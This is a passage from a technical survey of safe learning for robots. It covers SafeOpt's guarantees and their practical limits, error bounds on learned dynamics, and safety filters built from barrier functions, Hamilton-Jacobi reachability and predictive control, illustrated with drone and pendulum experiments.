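Later versions suited robots better. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified settings as safe directly from the Gaussian process. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allowed several safety constraints, separate from the performance score, and proved that the safe set must grow after a finite number of trials if it can grow at all.

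SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. If gains of 1.3 to 1.5 would crash the drone and the best gain is 2.0, safe trials below 1.3 will never certify it. The theorem therefore compares SafeOpt only with the best setting that safe steps can reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and SafeOpt comes within ε of that setting's score by the first trial t at which

t/(β′ₜγₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²

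N is the number of safely reachable settings and C depends on the measurement noise. The information gain γₜ is the most that t measurements can reveal about the function. It grows slowly for smooth functions, whose values at nearby settings are closely related, and faster for rough ones. Sui and colleagues write the half-width of the interval as √β′ₜ standard deviations, so √β′ₜ plays the role of β above, and they set

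β′ₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ)

where B limits the function's size and roughness, as the kernel measures them.

These numbers are far too conservative to use. Even if γₜ were only 1, the interval at the tenth trial with δ = 0.05 would extend 211 standard deviations in each direction. With 1,000 reachable settings, noise of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem would require more than a trillion trials. Sui and colleagues ran 100 trials per test on a grid of 2,500 settings.

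### When each trial moves the system

After testing one controller setting, an experimenter can try any other next, but a moving robot can get stuck, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did in its crater. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the approach to such robots. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the result of each action but not which states are safe. It uses a Gaussian process to learn a safety feature, such as the steepness of the ground. The robot may visit a state only if the state's safety feature meets the threshold with high probability and the robot can get there through safe states and get back. Among the states that qualify, the robot visits those where a measurement could show that other states are safe.

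The dynamics may also be unknown. The Gaussian process then predicts the next state from the current state and command, and the software has to establish safety from these uncertain predictions.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) estimates a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to rest. It uses a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that must decrease at every step. Suppose its value is 1.0 now and the model predicts 0.9 at the next step. If the prediction could be off by 0.05, the value is sure to decrease, but if it could be off by 0.15, the value might rise, so the software cannot yet count this state as safe. Data from inside the region already counted as safe reduce the errors and let the region grow. In simulation, a controller learned this way to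 balance an inverted pendulum without letting it fall.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) instead describes software that plans several commands ahead at every step. For every model error within the bounds, the plan must keep the system within its constraints and bring it to a region where a known controller can keep it safe. The software issues the first command and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which still leads to the safe region. A safety filter can use the same kind of plan to check another controller's commands. The drawback is computing time, since the software has to solve an optimization problem at every step.

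### How errors grow along a plan

A plan 50 steps long uses the model 50 times, and each prediction starts from the previous one. Let ε be the largest error in a single step and G the factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. After T steps the error can reach

ε (1 + G + G² + … + G^(T−1))

With ε = 1 mm and T = 50, the error can reach 10 mm if G = 0.9, 50 mm if G = 1 and 1.16 m if G = 1.1. At 100 commands per second, 50 steps last half a second. For an unstable system, even an accurate model may therefore not be enough to certify a plan of useful length. Feedback that corrects deviations from the planned path can lower G, and replanning helps because each new plan starts from a measured state.

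If normally distributed disturbances act on the system at every step, a proof can avoid this exponential growth, at least for expected cost. The disturbances already blur the next state, so a small model error barely changes the probabilities of where the system ends up. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to show that a model with an error of at most ζ in each state variable misjudges the expected cost of a T-step episode by at most

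Δ = ζ√n · T² · c_max/σ_w

where n is the number of state variables, c_max is the highest cost of one step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the disturbances. T appears squared because the model can err at each of T steps, and each error can affect the cost of up to T later steps.

Suppose ζ = 0.001, n = 4, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1. For an episode of 10 steps, the learner has to keep 2 units of cost in reserve. For 100 steps, the reserve is 200, which is twice the most such an episode can cost, so the learner could not certify anything. Reducing that reserve to 1 would require a model 200 times as accurate.

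### Violations against training data

A 2021 experiment shows how much a model can reduce the data needed for training. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan and colleagues trained several controllers to balance a pole on a simulated cart and recorded how often the controllers violated constraints as the training data increased.

GP-MPC plans ahead with a nominal model, corrects the model with a Gaussian process and tightens the constraints where predictions are uncertain. A second controller used a learned barrier function, which falls to zero at the edge of a safe set, and limited how fast the function could fall. Both started from a model whose parameters were 150% too high. The third controller, PPO with a safety layer, had no prior model. Its safety layer is a set of neural networks that learn an approximation of the constraints beforehand and correct commands that would break them.

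GP-MPC and the learned barrier function needed much less data to reduce constraint violations. After training, all three controllers rarely violated the constraints, and did so at about the same rate. Plain PPO also improved but did not match the two model-based methods.

The difference in control performance was similarly large. Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated data. It then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the prior model, so the experiment does not show that Gaussian processes would learn faster than neural networks from the same starting knowledge.

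They also had a simulated drone try to follow a path that ran outside its permitted region. GP-MPC followed the path as closely as it could without violating the constraints. Adding the safety layer to PPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

### Testing a policy on many possible systems

A learner could guarantee safety by finding the worst system consistent with its data and checking that a policy is safe even there. That search is usually intractable, so earlier algorithms approximated it and lost part of their guarantee. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a number of complete random functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of the system's dynamics. Before every episode, their algorithm, SBSRL, does the following:

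- It clips each sampled function to the current error bounds, which shrink as data arrive.
- It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most d − Δ on every sampled system, where d is the cost budget.
- It requires the policy to pass through states where the model is still uncertain. If no safe policy passes through enough of them, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

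With enough samples, at least one is probably within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe on all the samples is also safe on that one, and the reserve Δ covers the remaining difference from the real system. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used in training then has an expected cost within the budget, though individual episodes may still exceed it. The algorithm must start with a policy known to be safe for every system the prior model allows. As with SafeOpt's gap, it can find only policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

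The number of samples in the theorem is at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior model, and φ is a positive number that grows as ζ shrinks. With n = 2, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is more than 24,000 even if φ is negligible. With B = 5 it is more than 200 billion. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments.

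These experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its speed and swinging up a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. On the cart task, the learner started with recorded data. Over five seeds, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that made no allowance for uncertainty, checking only the Gaussian process's average prediction, broke the budget on both tasks.

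The experiments also included ActSafe, an algorithm that As, Sukhija and colleagues published in 2025. ActSafe is also pessimistic about cost, but it explores for a fixed number of episodes before it starts pursuing reward. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes. SBSRL could pursue reward from the start because its exploration requirement has no effect when the most rewarding policy already visits enough uncertain states. SBSRL also stayed safe with a smaller reserve than ActSafe needed.

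The main runs departed from the theorem in both the number of samples and the way they were drawn. For speed, the runs drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one complete function, and the proof does not cover this. In a separate test of the two sampling methods, drawing complete functions once, as the theorem requires, also produced no violations on either task, and final rewards were similar.

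Vignola and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind tyres, using the same set-up as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Including past measurements and commands brought the model's input to 45 numbers, which is hard for a Gaussian process to handle, so they used five neural networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy driving the car, about seven minutes at 60 steps per second. Over 75 further episodes, repeated with three seeds, the car's average collision cost stayed within the budget and its reward improved. When they applied the constraint only to the networks' average estimate, the collision cost during training was higher.

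The theorem does not apply to the neural-network version. Five networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, especially in states the data do not cover.

### When the error bound is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about functions that the learner has not yet seen. Without these assumptions, the learner could not tell the two worlds apart, and if they are false, the guarantees no longer hold.

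The rule refused the setting with a mean of 0.3 and a deviation of 0.2. If the engineer had assumed a length scale four times too long, the nearest measurement would have seemed four times closer, the deviation would have come out at about 0.05, and the lower bound would have been 0.2. The rule would then have admitted the setting. Surprising measurements would not correct this by themselves, because σ depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their values. The engineer can re-estimate the length scale from data, but the first trials have to be safe before those data exist.

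Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of set β by rule of thumb, typically to 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical values were too large. They acknowledge that such versions have worked on real robots. But a 2-sigma bound is right 97.7% of the time for one setting, whereas safety requires the bounds to hold at every setting throughout the search. With 100 independent settings, the chance that at least one true score lies below its bound is 90%. The actual chance is lower because scores at nearby settings are related, but the 97.7% figure for one setting still doesn't carry over to the whole search.

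More recent theory gives a much smaller valid β, equal to B plus a term that depends on the noise and the data. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on 100 random functions of a single variable, each with B = 10, so a valid β was above 10. They ran each method 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is the score of the method's estimated best setting, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

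| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct B = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct bound B, SafeOpt was safe, but in almost a third of the runs it never began to explore. Doubling B for extra safety kept two thirds of the runs from exploring. Underestimating B allowed exploration but caused safety violations, which were more frequent on some functions than on average. On the worst function, more than one run in eight was unsafe, although the intended failure probability was 1%.

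An engineer therefore needs a fairly accurate value of B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that there is no practical way to get one. B is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel defines. Mathematicians understand this norm well, but it has no simple connection to anything an engineer would know about a drone. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the argument for control engineers and concludes that nobody can currently ensure in practice that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe if their safety depends on this bound.

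### Two ways to replace the bound

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It admits a setting x′ if an earlier measurement y at a setting x satisfies

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With y = 0.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, every setting within a distance of 0.2 is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to test next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't cause a crash. LoSBO had no violations in the comparison and the best final performance.

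Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that engineers don't know the Lipschitz constant either, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating B. The LoSBO experiments do not settle this, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They argue that a limit on slope at least has a clear meaning. An engineer may be able to say how much a drone's stopping distance changes with speed, but could hardly give the norm of that relationship in a function space. This argument seems right for quantities with known physics, but less convincing for an overall performance score.

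Slopes can also be extreme where safety matters. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if a = 0.9999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A slope limit large enough to cover this jump would certify almost nothing elsewhere.

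They instead estimate B from data. After each trial, the software generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 known functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The software makes separate estimates for small regions around the tested settings, so a steep edge elsewhere does not make every trial too cautious.

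Tokmak and colleagues adjusted trained policies for six simulated systems after changing the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. Their algorithm improved the policies for all six systems without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the guess for B was low, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when the guess was high. On a real rotary pendulum, the new algorithm tuned two controller gains in 30 trials, all of them safe.

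The formal guarantee is weaker than this record. With the settings used, it gives 99% confidence that the chance of a run with no unsafe trial is at least 89%. It also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that real functions come from. The method therefore replaces a guess about B with an assumption about what typical functions look like, and it could still fail on an unusually rough system.

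### The cost of more dimensions

SafeOpt checks every setting on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings, three give a million and eight give 10¹⁶. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three parameters. A coarser grid does not solve the problem, because neighbouring settings may then be too far apart for SafeOpt to infer from one that the next is safe. In Tokmak and colleagues' tests with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt barely explored even with a low guess for B.

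Both groups avoid the large grid. A second algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues searches directly inside the balls that LoSBO certifies around each tested setting, and Tokmak and colleagues place a separate fine grid in each small region. These changes save computation, but each trial still certifies only the settings near it. If a safe trial certifies a cube a fifth as wide as the parameter range, covering the whole range takes 25 cubes for two parameters and 390,625 for eight. Getting from a starting point to a better setting can take far fewer, but it does not show that the setting found is the best one.

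Learning the dynamics adds further computing time, because every step of every episode is a data point. The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as much data takes 1,000 times as long. A robot that sends 100 commands per second collects 10,000 points in less than two minutes. This is one reason researchers switch to neural networks on larger systems and give up the proof.

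## Filters that check every action

A safety filter applies an error bound to single commands instead of whole policies or controller settings. The policy proposes a command, and the filter passes it on if the system is certain to stay in a safe set afterwards. Otherwise the filter changes the command, usually as little as possible. The policy can then be anything, including an untrained neural network. The filter's task is to find

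the u closest to u_prop such that f(x, u) + w ∈ S for every w ∈ W

where x is the current state, u_prop the proposed command, f the nominal model, S the safe set and W the set of model errors that the designer allows for.

In a system with one state variable, x′ = x + u + w, x must not exceed 1 and u can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.7 the policy proposes u = 0.5, which would take x to about 1.2. If w can be as large as 0.1, the largest safe command is 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the filter sends 0.2. If more data then show that w never exceeds 0.02, the filter can send 0.28. More data would not shrink any part of w that comes from gusts of wind.

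A large error bound can also leave no safe set. If the lowest possible command were −0.05, an error of 0.1 could push x up by 0.05 at every step, so no state would be safe. With an error bound of 0.02, every x up to 1 would be safe. A learner with a poor model may therefore need data from another source before a filter can work.

### Three ways to build the check

In this example the safe set is just x ≤ 1, but for a drone, the designer has to work out which combinations of position and speed leave the drone enough room to stop before a wall.

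A control barrier function h(x) is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, for example by requiring

h(x′) ≥ ρh(x)

at every step, with ρ between 0 and 1. In the scalar example h = 1 − x, which is 0.3 at x = 0.7. With ρ = 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.15, so x′ can be at most 0.85, and with an error bound of 0.1 the filter allows only u = 0.05. A larger ρ makes the system slow down earlier.

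The designer has to choose h well. For a drone flying at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Distance alone doesn't work because it ignores speed. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest safe command is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly. Finding h is harder, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

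Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of asking the designer for it. Let l(x) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, against the worst possible errors:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }

If V is negative, no command can guarantee safety. For the drone 1 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and no model error, V is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 m. The filter can leave the policy alone while V is well above zero and apply the safest command when V is close to zero. However, the computer has to compute V over a grid of states, which grows as quickly with extra variables as SafeOpt's grid does. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

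A predictive filter plans ahead at every step, like the software of Koller and colleagues, and picks the safe plan whose first command is closest to the proposed one. It does this without computing the whole safe set. Each plan must end in a safe region called the terminal set, and for a drone, hovering is a natural choice for this region.

| Filter | What the designer supplies | Work in advance | Work at every step |
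|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The function h and a model of how commands change it | Finding h | A small optimisation |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | A full model with an error bound | Computing V for every state on a grid | Looking up V |
| Predictive | A model with an error bound, a terminal set and its controller | Computing the terminal set | Planning many steps ahead |

### Replacing, projecting and masking

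Sending the closest safe command, as in the definition above, is called projection. A filter can also replace an unsafe command with an unrelated safe one, chosen at random or supplied by a failsafe controller. Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe command.

The choice between projection and random replacement affects what the learner explores. In the scalar example with an error bound of 0.1, the safe commands at x = 0.7 run from −0.5 to 0.2. An untrained policy that picks uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 would choose an unsafe command 30% of the time. Projection changes each unsafe command to 0.2, whereas random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range.

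Masking is simple for a short list of commands, since the software can delete the unsafe ones. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues rescaled the policy's whole range to fit inside the safe one. Their formula needs both ranges to have the same centre, so here the policy could choose only between −0.2 and 0.2 and would lose the strongest braking commands, even though they are safe.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on their pendulum and quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. Random replacement earned the most reward on average on the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, and it intervened less often than projection. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller already exists, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution, and partly because projection puts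 the system at the edge of the safe set. After the command of 0.2 and an error of 0.1, x is exactly 1, and only commands of −0.1 or lower are safe at the next step.

They also varied what the learner records after a correction. If the policy proposes 0.5 and the filter sends 0.2, the learner can store the result under either number. PPO, an on-policy method, learned worse when it stored the command sent, although that seems the more accurate record. Storing the proposed command and subtracting a penalty for the correction worked best, and beat the average of the unfiltered learners. Those learners still violated constraints after their performance had levelled off.

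The ranking of the three approaches is weak evidence of how they would rank on larger robots, because both tasks are small balancing problems and the rescaling method puts masking at a disadvantage whenever the safe range is lopsided.

### Mapping choices into the feasible set

Later work tries to give the policy the whole safe range. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2024 method by Stolz and colleagues for safe sets that are convex polytopes, shapes with flat faces and no dents or gaps. The paper's own method removes this restriction by learning the mapping.

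The method trains two networks in turn. The first takes a state and a number z (or several) and outputs a command. It is trained using a feasibility model, which indicates whether a given command is acceptable in a given state. Training pushes the network to produce all acceptable commands about equally often as z varies, and unacceptable ones as rarely as possible. In the scalar example, values of z from −1 to 1 should cover commands from −0.5 to 0.2. The second network then learns the task by choosing z. The first network can train on the feasibility model alone, without trials on the real system.

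Theile and colleagues tested this method on a simulated robot arm among obstacles, using an exact feasibility model, and on a path-planning task, using an approximate one. It outperformed Lagrangian methods and projection, especially with the approximate model. This may be partly because projection always moves an unsafe command to the edge of the feasible set, where an error in the model matters most.

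The method does not guarantee safety, and Theile and colleagues say that this was not their aim. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but cannot drive straight on, the acceptable steering commands form two separate ranges. The network's output changes continuously with z, so if it can produce commands in both ranges, some values of z must produce a command in the gap between them. Training can make those values rare but cannot remove them. On a real machine, a filter would still have to check the network's commands.

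### Training with the filter switched on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied three changes to the training of a PPO controller that has a predictive filter:

- The filter checks every command during training, not just afterwards.
- The learner loses α‖u_prop − u_sent‖² of reward at each step, where u_sent is the command after filtering and α sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the penalties for violations discussed earlier, this one applies before anything has gone wrong.
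- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The software draws random starting states until one passes.

The last change matters because no filter can prevent a crash when a drone starts 1 m from a wall and is flying toward it at 4 m/s. It is also the hardest change to reproduce outside a simulator, because a real drone has to fly to its starting state.

In the main test, a simulated Crazyflie drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have broken the constraints. The reward was at most 1 per step, so the maximum return was 250. The table gives averages over five seeds. The constant penalty in the second row is 0.1 for each step that violates a constraint.

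| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

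Filtering cut the share of steps that violated constraints from 82.8% to 0.22%. The unfiltered share was so high partly because ordinary PPO got no signal about the constraints and was given a path that led outside them. But even with the best penalty for violations, 67.0% of steps violated the constraints, so the filter accounts for most of the difference.

The filtered learner also needed 2.5 times fewer interactions than ordinary PPO to pass a return of 200, probably because it spent no time learning about states that a filtered drone never visits. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the changes separately, filtering reduced violations the most, starting in safe states sped up learning the most, and penalizing corrections made the commands smoother.

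Each training step took about five times as long to compute, 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3. Even with 2.5 times fewer steps, reaching a return of 200 in the simulator would take about twice as long. On a real drone that sends 50 commands per second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds either way, so needing fewer steps would matter more than the extra computation.

The filter did not eliminate violations because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened its constraints. A predictive filter with strict constraints sometimes finds no plan, so they let the plan break a state constraint with a penalty, which meant the filter could always find one. At 50 steps per second, a violation rate of 0.22% is one violating step about every nine seconds of training. Softening the constraints therefore gave up the strict filter's theoretical guarantee, although the filtered controllers had no violations in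 the tests after training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* achieved zero violations during training on two *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, using a filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow. The learner's return was at least as high as that of unfiltered SAC or CPO. An approximate filter that relied on a learned value instead reduced violations sharply but did not eliminate them. Both filters ran in simulated environments, where a filter that simulates outcomes can be as accurate as the environment itself.

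### Taking the filter away

The controller trained with α = 1 had the highest return in the table, but when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed its filter, its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. It had trained only on the results of corrected commands. If it proposed 0.5 and the filter sent 0.2, it learned that proposing 0.5 works well. A small penalty for corrections does little to discourage such proposals.

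At α = 10, the controller's average return was the same with and without the filter, which suggests that it had learned to propose commands that needed few corrections. But its results without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50. Every controller in the study violated the constraints without the filter, including those trained with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter on.

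The opposite mismatch, adding a filter only after training, does less harm. Ordinary PPO lost about a tenth of its return this way because the controller kept choosing actions that the filter had to correct. The commands then often swing back and forth, which engineers call chattering. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the controller learns tactics that avoid needless corrections.

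Some robots cannot run a filter, for instance because their onboard computer is too slow or their sensors are too noisy. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains humanoid policies in simulation with both a barrier-function filter and a reward term that favours commands the filter would accept. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot and a formula instead of an optimisation, which keeps training fast. After training, a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

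This shows that a policy can learn much of the behavior a filter enforces, but without the filter's guarantee. Even in the simulator, Yang and colleagues' proof allows a small violation that depends on the time step's length, because the formula assumes continuous control.

### When the error bound is wrong

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew controllers on a real Crazyflie. All of them had been trained in simulation, so these flights provide no evidence about accidents while learning on hardware. Each controller flew five times with a filter. The one trained with α = 1 had an average return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 for ordinary PPO and 311.7 for PPO with a penalty for violations. The gain over the better baseline was only about 1.4%.

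Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose the filter's error bound by comparing the model's predictions with recorded flights. The largest error was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.0515. They therefore designed the filter on the assumption that errors would stay below this bound, even though they had already recorded larger ones.

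In the scalar example, a bound of 0.0515 allows a command of 0.2485 at x = 0.7. If the error is then 0.1267, x reaches 1.075 and breaks the constraint, even though the filter worked as designed. Using the full 0.1267 as the bound would have limited the command to 0.1733. Even if errors followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations, or about one every 30 seconds at the drone's 25 commands per second.

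Using the largest recorded error would have been safer, but a later error could still exceed it. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the n recorded ones, the chance that it exceeds them all is about 1 in n + 1.

An error bound that is too small does not always lead to an accident, because the true error may push the system away from the constraint, or the filter may bring the system back at the next step. Otherwise, safety depends on the margin the designer left elsewhere, such as between the constraint and the actual wall.

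### Filters that adapt in operation

A fixed bound has to cover the worst conditions the designer can foresee, so it is usually too conservative. Three filters from autumn 2026 use recent data to adjust their model, their bound or both.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict the nominal model's error. The network retrains in the background about twice a second. Ten times a second, conformal calibration sets a margin based on the network's recent prediction errors, giving more weight to the latest ones. The filter then applies a barrier condition that accounts for both the predicted error and the margin. An earlier version, *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025), also adapted in flight, but it had no safety guarantee and sometimes violated constraints while the network was still adapting.

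They tested the newer filter on a 38 g drone that flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The table shows averages over five flights per filter.

| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned correction | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, with a simple formula for the wind | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural network, in use after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
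| Neural network, in use after about 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural network, trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural network, trained beforehand on 300 s of flight | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The learned correction let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case margin did, but the drone also spent more time in violation, at 0.38% of a 150-second flight, or a little over half a second. The theory allows for some violations because the margin was meant to cover only 90% of errors. Waiting for more data before relying on the network reduced violations by almost three quarters, whereas more training beforehand brought the drone closer to the obstacles and made violations more frequent.

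Pan and colleagues also derived a stricter margin from their theorem. In one simulated test, it kept the system an average of 1.10 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.16 m for the simpler margin and 1.61 m for the worst-case filter. Most of the benefit of learning came from the simpler margin, which has less theoretical support.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. Its filter stores up to 250,000 candidate models, for example one for each combination of wind strength and direction. At every step, it scores the models by how well they predicted the last few steps, then enforces the barrier condition for every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best. At η = 0 the condition covers only the best model, and a large η extends it to all of them. In simulated flights, raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7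 to 26.7 cm.

This filter can react quickly because it uses only recent data, which on a real Crazyflie meant the last three steps, or 0.06 seconds. The drone flew past an obstacle in a fan's wind eight times without a violation, while the same filter with a fixed model failed in six of eight flights. Eight flights without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The hardware tests also used η = 0, so they show that fast adaptation helps but not how well the safety margin works.

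In the simulations, there was also sometimes no command that satisfied every condition, and the software then sent the policy's original command unchecked. All the collisions under the rival adaptive filters followed such a failure. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when no command passes the filter. If a previously verified plan exists, continuing it, as a predictive filter does, is better than sending an unchecked command.

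*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adapts a filter that works from camera images. The filter learns a Hamilton–Jacobi value V in the latent state of a world model, so it can handle far more than four variables, but V is no longer computed exactly. After each step, the filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one inferred from the new image. It uses recent differences to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest V in that ball. When it has little data, it uses the largest permitted radius, so it starts out cautious.

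The update keeps the share of misses, meaning errors outside the ball, near a target, here 20%. After a miss, the allowed share falls by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the ball. After a hit, it rises by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. The target applies only to the average, so the misses could all come just before an accident. The formal result for the hardware settings is weaker and guarantees only that, with probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the ball's radius on at most about 45% of steps in a long run.

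The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Cao and Bansal had a real robot arm tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements with each filter switched on, for 480 runs in total. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival filter rescued only half as many failing throws as theirs. One rival measured uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks, which stayed low because the networks made the same wrong prediction. This also happened in a simulation where a car entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Cao and Bansal note that their filter offers no formal safety guarantee and can respond only after an error has appeared.

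In all three sets of hardware tests, the filter adapted while the controller it supervised stayed fixed or the robot replayed recordings. A learning policy would make filtering harder, because the policy keeps changing which states the system visits, and a filter that becomes less cautious lets the policy go further. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by relearning the filter in every round of policy training, using the latest model and the previous round's policy, with a penalty for excessive corrections. The new filter trains on sequences that the model generates, so any mistakes it makes while learning happen in the model.

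## Moving the risky trials off the real system

A controller can also make its early mistakes where they do no harm, and start on the real system once it fails less often. In the earlier example, a drone that began with violations in 5% of its episodes had about 10 violations in total. If practice in a simulator lowers the starting rate to 0.5% and the rate then falls at the same speed, the drone has about one. The gain disappears if the controller learns behaviors in the simulator that take ten times as long to correct.

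| Source of practice | Where the mistakes happen | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | In software | Whether the real system behaves like the simulated one |
| Recorded data | In the past, if at all | What follows from actions that nobody recorded |
| Demonstrations | Few happen, because a skilled person is in control | How to recover from states that the person avoids |
| Supervised trials | On the real machine, within limits | Whether the supervisor reacts in time |

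### Simulators with randomised physics

Designers rarely know a machine's exact mass or friction. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws these values from a range, and the policy has to work for all of them. If there is a cost budget, it usually applies to the average cost over the range.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the real cost can still be higher. First, an average can hide a high cost in some conditions. Suppose a policy has no cost on nine simulated floors and a cost of 200 on the tenth, the most slippery. The average is 20, within a budget of 25, but a robot on a real floor like the tenth would have a cost of 200 in every episode. Second, simulators are inaccurate, so the real system may fall outside the simulated range. Practice with drones that brake at 4 to 6 m/s² does not ensure safety with one that brakes at 3.5 m/s².

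As and colleagues bound the difference:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γLD/(1 − γ)

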